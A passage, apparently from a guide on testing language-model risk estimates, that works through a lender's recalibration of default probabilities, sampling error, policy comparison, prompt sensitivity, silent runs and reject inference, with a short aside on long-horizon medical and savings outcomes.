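| Retest | Repeats the test whenever any recorded part changes | The changed model fails |

The lender treats the version, prompt, settings and post-processing as one model because changing any of them can change the estimate. Post-processing includes averaging repeated answers and applying the recalibration equation. An employee who rewrites the prompt therefore creates a new model, even if the supplier has changed nothing.

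**Later cases.** Ideally, every test case is more recent than the language model's training data. This is hard to achieve for twelve-month defaults. In December 2026, the lender has complete outcomes only for loans made by December 2025. If the model's training data run to January 2026, all those loans began before the data ended. The lender could test an older version, if it is willing to use that version, or rely on private loan files that are unlikely to be in the training text. If it uses the private files, it should treat the result as provisional and repeat the test in 2027.

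**The correction.** On the older 2,000 loans, the language model's estimates average 24%, although only 8% of the borrowers defaulted. The difference in log-odds is

ln(0.24/0.76) − ln(0.08/0.92) ≈ −1.15 + 2.44 = 1.29

Subtracting 1.29 from an estimate's log-odds divides its odds by about 3.6. A stated 50% has odds of 1, which become 0.275, or a probability of about 22%:

| Stated by the language model | After the correction |
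|---|---|
| 10% | 3% |
| 24% | 8% |
| 29% | 10% |
| 50% | 22% |

The lender's 10% threshold therefore corresponds to a stated probability of about 29%.

This calculation is only a first approximation, because shifting every estimate by a given amount does not usually shift the average by the same amount. Suppose the model gave half of the borrowers 8% and the other half 40%. The correction would turn these into 2.3% and 15.5%, which average 8.9%, above the observed 8%. Matching the observed rate would take a shift of about 1.42. Similarly, the diabetes system's averages imply a shift of 1.44, but the fitted shift was 1.57. The lender should therefore fit the intercept and slope to the individual outcomes and use the calculation from averages as a check.

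**Sampling error.** With 2,000 cases, the lender knows the 8% default rate to within about 1.2 percentage points, at 95% confidence. For a subgroup of 100, the margin is about five points, so an observed 8% could mean a true rate anywhere from 3% to 13%. The lender cannot tell whether the subgroup's true rate is below the threshold for profitable lending. It would need about 700 cases to reduce the margin to two points. Until then, it should record the subgroup as untested rather than passed.

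**The comparison.** The lender next applies several policies to the newer 2,000 loans, of which 160 defaulted. Suppose these are the results:

| Policy | Applicants refused | Of whom default | Profit on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone | 0 | 0 | $40,000 |
| Language model, uncorrected | 1,550 | 151 | $36,000 |
| Language model, corrected | 500 | 80 | $70,000 |
| Logistic regression | 500 | 90 | $80,000 |
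| Average of the last two models | 500 | 95 | $85,000 |

Without the correction, the lender would do worse than if it approved everyone. With the correction, the language model is useful but earns $10,000 less than the logistic regression, though that gap may be luck. If the two models disagree about 40 of the defaulters and the regression is right about 25 of them, the regression leads by ten, and chance typically moves such a lead by about six. Still, the language model is harder to explain to a refused applicant and depends on a supplier, so the lender should choose it only if it is clearly better. The average of the two models looks best here, but its advantage of five defaulters is too small to justify running both.

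**Rewordings and repeats.** The lender asks the model about 200 applications in several wordings, with the facts in different orders, and repeats each question. It then counts how many decisions change. A change of wording can move every estimate in the same direction, and averaging repeated answers does not correct this shift. Suppose a new prompt raises the average stated probability from 24% to 30%. The old correction turns 30% into 10.6%, so the lender would refuse an average applicant whose true risk is still 8%. The lender should therefore keep the wording and the order of the facts constant, and fit a new correction if it changes either.

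**The cost of an error.** Suppose 300 of the approved borrowers have corrected estimates between 8% and 10%, and 27 of them (9%) defaulted. The lender earned an average of $10 per loan. But with only 300 loans, the true default rate could be as high as 12.2%. At that rate, the lender would lose an average of $22 per loan, or $6,600 on a similar group of 300. To know the rate to within one percentage point, the lender would need more than 3,000 loans in this band, and it does not have that many. It can accept a possible loss of $6,600, or lower its threshold to 8% until it has more data.

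In a silent run, the lender produces estimates for live applications for three months while staff keep using the old scorecard. The lender looks for unreadable documents, answers without a number, and applications that the supplier's filters block. If 1% of answers fail, 500 of its 50,000 applicants a year will need another method. The lender also compares the live estimates with those from the test. If the average stated probability rises from 24% to 30%, either the applicants have become riskier or something in the live files differs from the old ones. The scorecard's estimates for the same people help the lender tell which explanation is right.

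**Retesting.** When the supplier releases a new version, the lender repeats the test before switching. Asking 16 times about each of the 4,000 applications costs $320 at half a cent an answer, which is too little to justify skipping the test. The staff time to review the results will cost much more. The lender should also regularly replace the oldest test loans with new ones to avoid tuning its prompts to the same cases.

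### Outcomes that take years

A lender that makes three-year loans cannot wait three years to approve a model, but it can test the model's estimates of the chance of default within twelve months. If 40% of defaults on its past three-year loans came in the first year, a first-year default rate of 2.4% suggests a rate of about 6% over the whole loan. This assumes that the timing of defaults stays the same. A recession could change that timing, so the lender should approve the model for a limited period and check again each year.

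A correction that works for one period may not work for another. *Good Rankings, Wrong Probabilities* (2026) examines fitted models of cancer survival that ranked patients well but gave unreliable probabilities. Platt scaling improved calibration at the one time point tested. Isotonic regression, fitted to only about 360 patients, failed in four of five test rounds. A hospital that wants both one-year and five-year survival estimates should therefore fit and test a correction for each.

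A clinic could compare the language model's estimates of ten-year heart disease risk with those from an established score such as QRISK3. If the estimates differ greatly for a certain kind of patient, the clinic would know where to look for errors. Agreement would not prove that the model is accurate, and if the two mostly agree, the clinic might as well use the established score, which researchers have already tested on actual outcomes.

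A twenty-year savings plan offers no useful test of a language model's probability estimates, so the model should not supply the probability. An adviser can use the model to collect the client's balance, savings and retirement date from documents. After checking those facts, the adviser can use a simulation with stated assumptions to calculate the chance of success.

### Outcomes seen only for accepted applicants

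The 4,000 applications in the test had known outcomes, but in practice a lender knows outcomes only for people it approved. Suppose 1,000 applicants had similar estimates from the language model. Using its old scorecard, the lender approved 700 of them, and 56 (8%) defaulted. If none of the 300 refused applicants would have defaulted, the true rate for all 1,000 is 5.6%. If all of them would have, it is 35.6%. The true rate is probably a little above 8%, because the refused applicants had worse scores on the old scorecard, but the lender can't confirm this from its data.

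If the lender fits its correction only to approved borrowers, the estimates may be too low for the kind of people it used to refuse. The safest response is to use the language model only for applicants whom the old policy would have approved. The lender can then use the model to refuse some of them, but not to approve anyone the old policy would have refused.

The lender can learn about applicants it would otherwise reject by approving a few of them at random. Suppose 2,000 applicants a year have corrected estimates between 10% and 20%, and the lender approves 200 of them by lottery. If 15% default, it loses an average of $50 a loan, or $10,000 in total, and learns the group's default rate to within about five percentage points. When it refits the correction, it should count each of these borrowers ten times, because each represents ten applicants. In the EU, a lender can lend only to consumers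 who are likely to meet their obligations, so it may have to limit the lottery to people just above the threshold or not hold one.

Credit agency records are a cheaper source. They may show whether a refused applicant took a similar loan elsewhere and repaid it. But applicants whom another lender accepted were probably the better risks, and their loans may have had different rates and terms.

Insurers have much the same problem, because they see claims only from people who accepted their price. Hospitals usually learn what happened to every patient, but treatment changes the outcome. The silent run is especially valuable to hospitals because it is their last chance to compare the new estimates with outcomes those estimates have not influenced.
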